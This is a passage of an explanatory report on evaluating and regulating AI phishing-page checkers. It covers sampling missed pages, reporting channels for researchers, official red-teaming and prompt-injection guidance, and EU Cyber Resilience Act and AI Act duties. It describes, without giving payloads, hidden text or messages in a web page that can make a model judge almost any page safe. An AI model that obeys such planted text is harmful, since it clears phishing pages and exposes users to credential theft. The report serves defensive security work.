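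A purely random sample would waste most of the reviewers' time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a phishing checker allows a million pages, including 500 phishing pages that it missed. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one of the missed pages. If 300 of them are among 20,000 pages that both ask for a password and contain hidden text, a random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 15. Because the sample covers one in 20 pages in the group, reviewers would multiply 15 by 20 to estimate that the group contains 300 misses. They would still need a smaller random sample of the other pages, since a new attack may have neither feature.

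Customers and outside researchers will find other evasions and need a way to report them. NCSC and CISA recommend that developers give researchers permission to look for vulnerabilities and report them. A clear channel might have given Cylance some warning of Skylight Cyber's method. The same channel should accept complaints from the owners of wrongly blocked sites. Staff have to verify both kinds of report before using them as training labels.

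### Official advice

Official guidance supports most of this programme but is not binding. NCSC and CISA recommend modelling threats, evaluating security before release with methods such as red teaming, monitoring inputs and outputs, and treating major updates like new versions. They also advise providers to tell users about known limitations. For a website checker, these could include the kinds of page it cannot read and what it does after a timeout.

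In later, more pessimistic advice, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and warns against relying on products that claim to stop injection or on lists of forbidden phrases. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is a good argument against letting a phishing checker clear a page on the model's verdict alone.

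Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise designers to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. They also advise researchers to try to break their own defences. They state that NIST's guidance is voluntary, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that level depends on the use. None of these documents gives vendors a target for the maximum attack success rate.

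### Duties under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software and the remote processing that supports it. A model on the vendor's servers can therefore fall under the act as part of a browser or desktop product. It is less certain whether the act covers a checker that customers use only as an online service.

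The act also lists "important" products, and the European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) reproduces that list. It includes browsers, systems that collect and analyse security events, and software that finds, removes or quarantines malicious software, such as malware scanners. A tool that checks only for phishing pages may fall outside the list, because a fake login page is not necessarily malicious software, but the tool can still be an ordinary product under the act.

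Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's guide *Get Ready* (2026). The other main duties, including conformity assessment of new products, apply from 11 December 2027. They cover both the security of the product and how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*.

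Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products sold before December 2027 generally face the later duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. But the reporting duty applies to products of any age, even after support ends, though manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws. Vendors that frequently retrain their models will need to know when a new model counts as a substantial modification.

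It is also unclear when an evasion becomes a reportable vulnerability. Every detector misses some phishing pages, and reporting each one would help nobody. A hidden message that makes a product mark almost any page as safe looks much more like a software flaw. Vendors should decide in advance who will make this judgement. Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain.

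The EU's AI Act separately requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be robust. An ordinary phishing checker is probably not high-risk, since security products are not automatically classed that way. A vendor that also uses its model for another purpose, such as assessing employees' behaviour, would have to check whether that use is high-risk.
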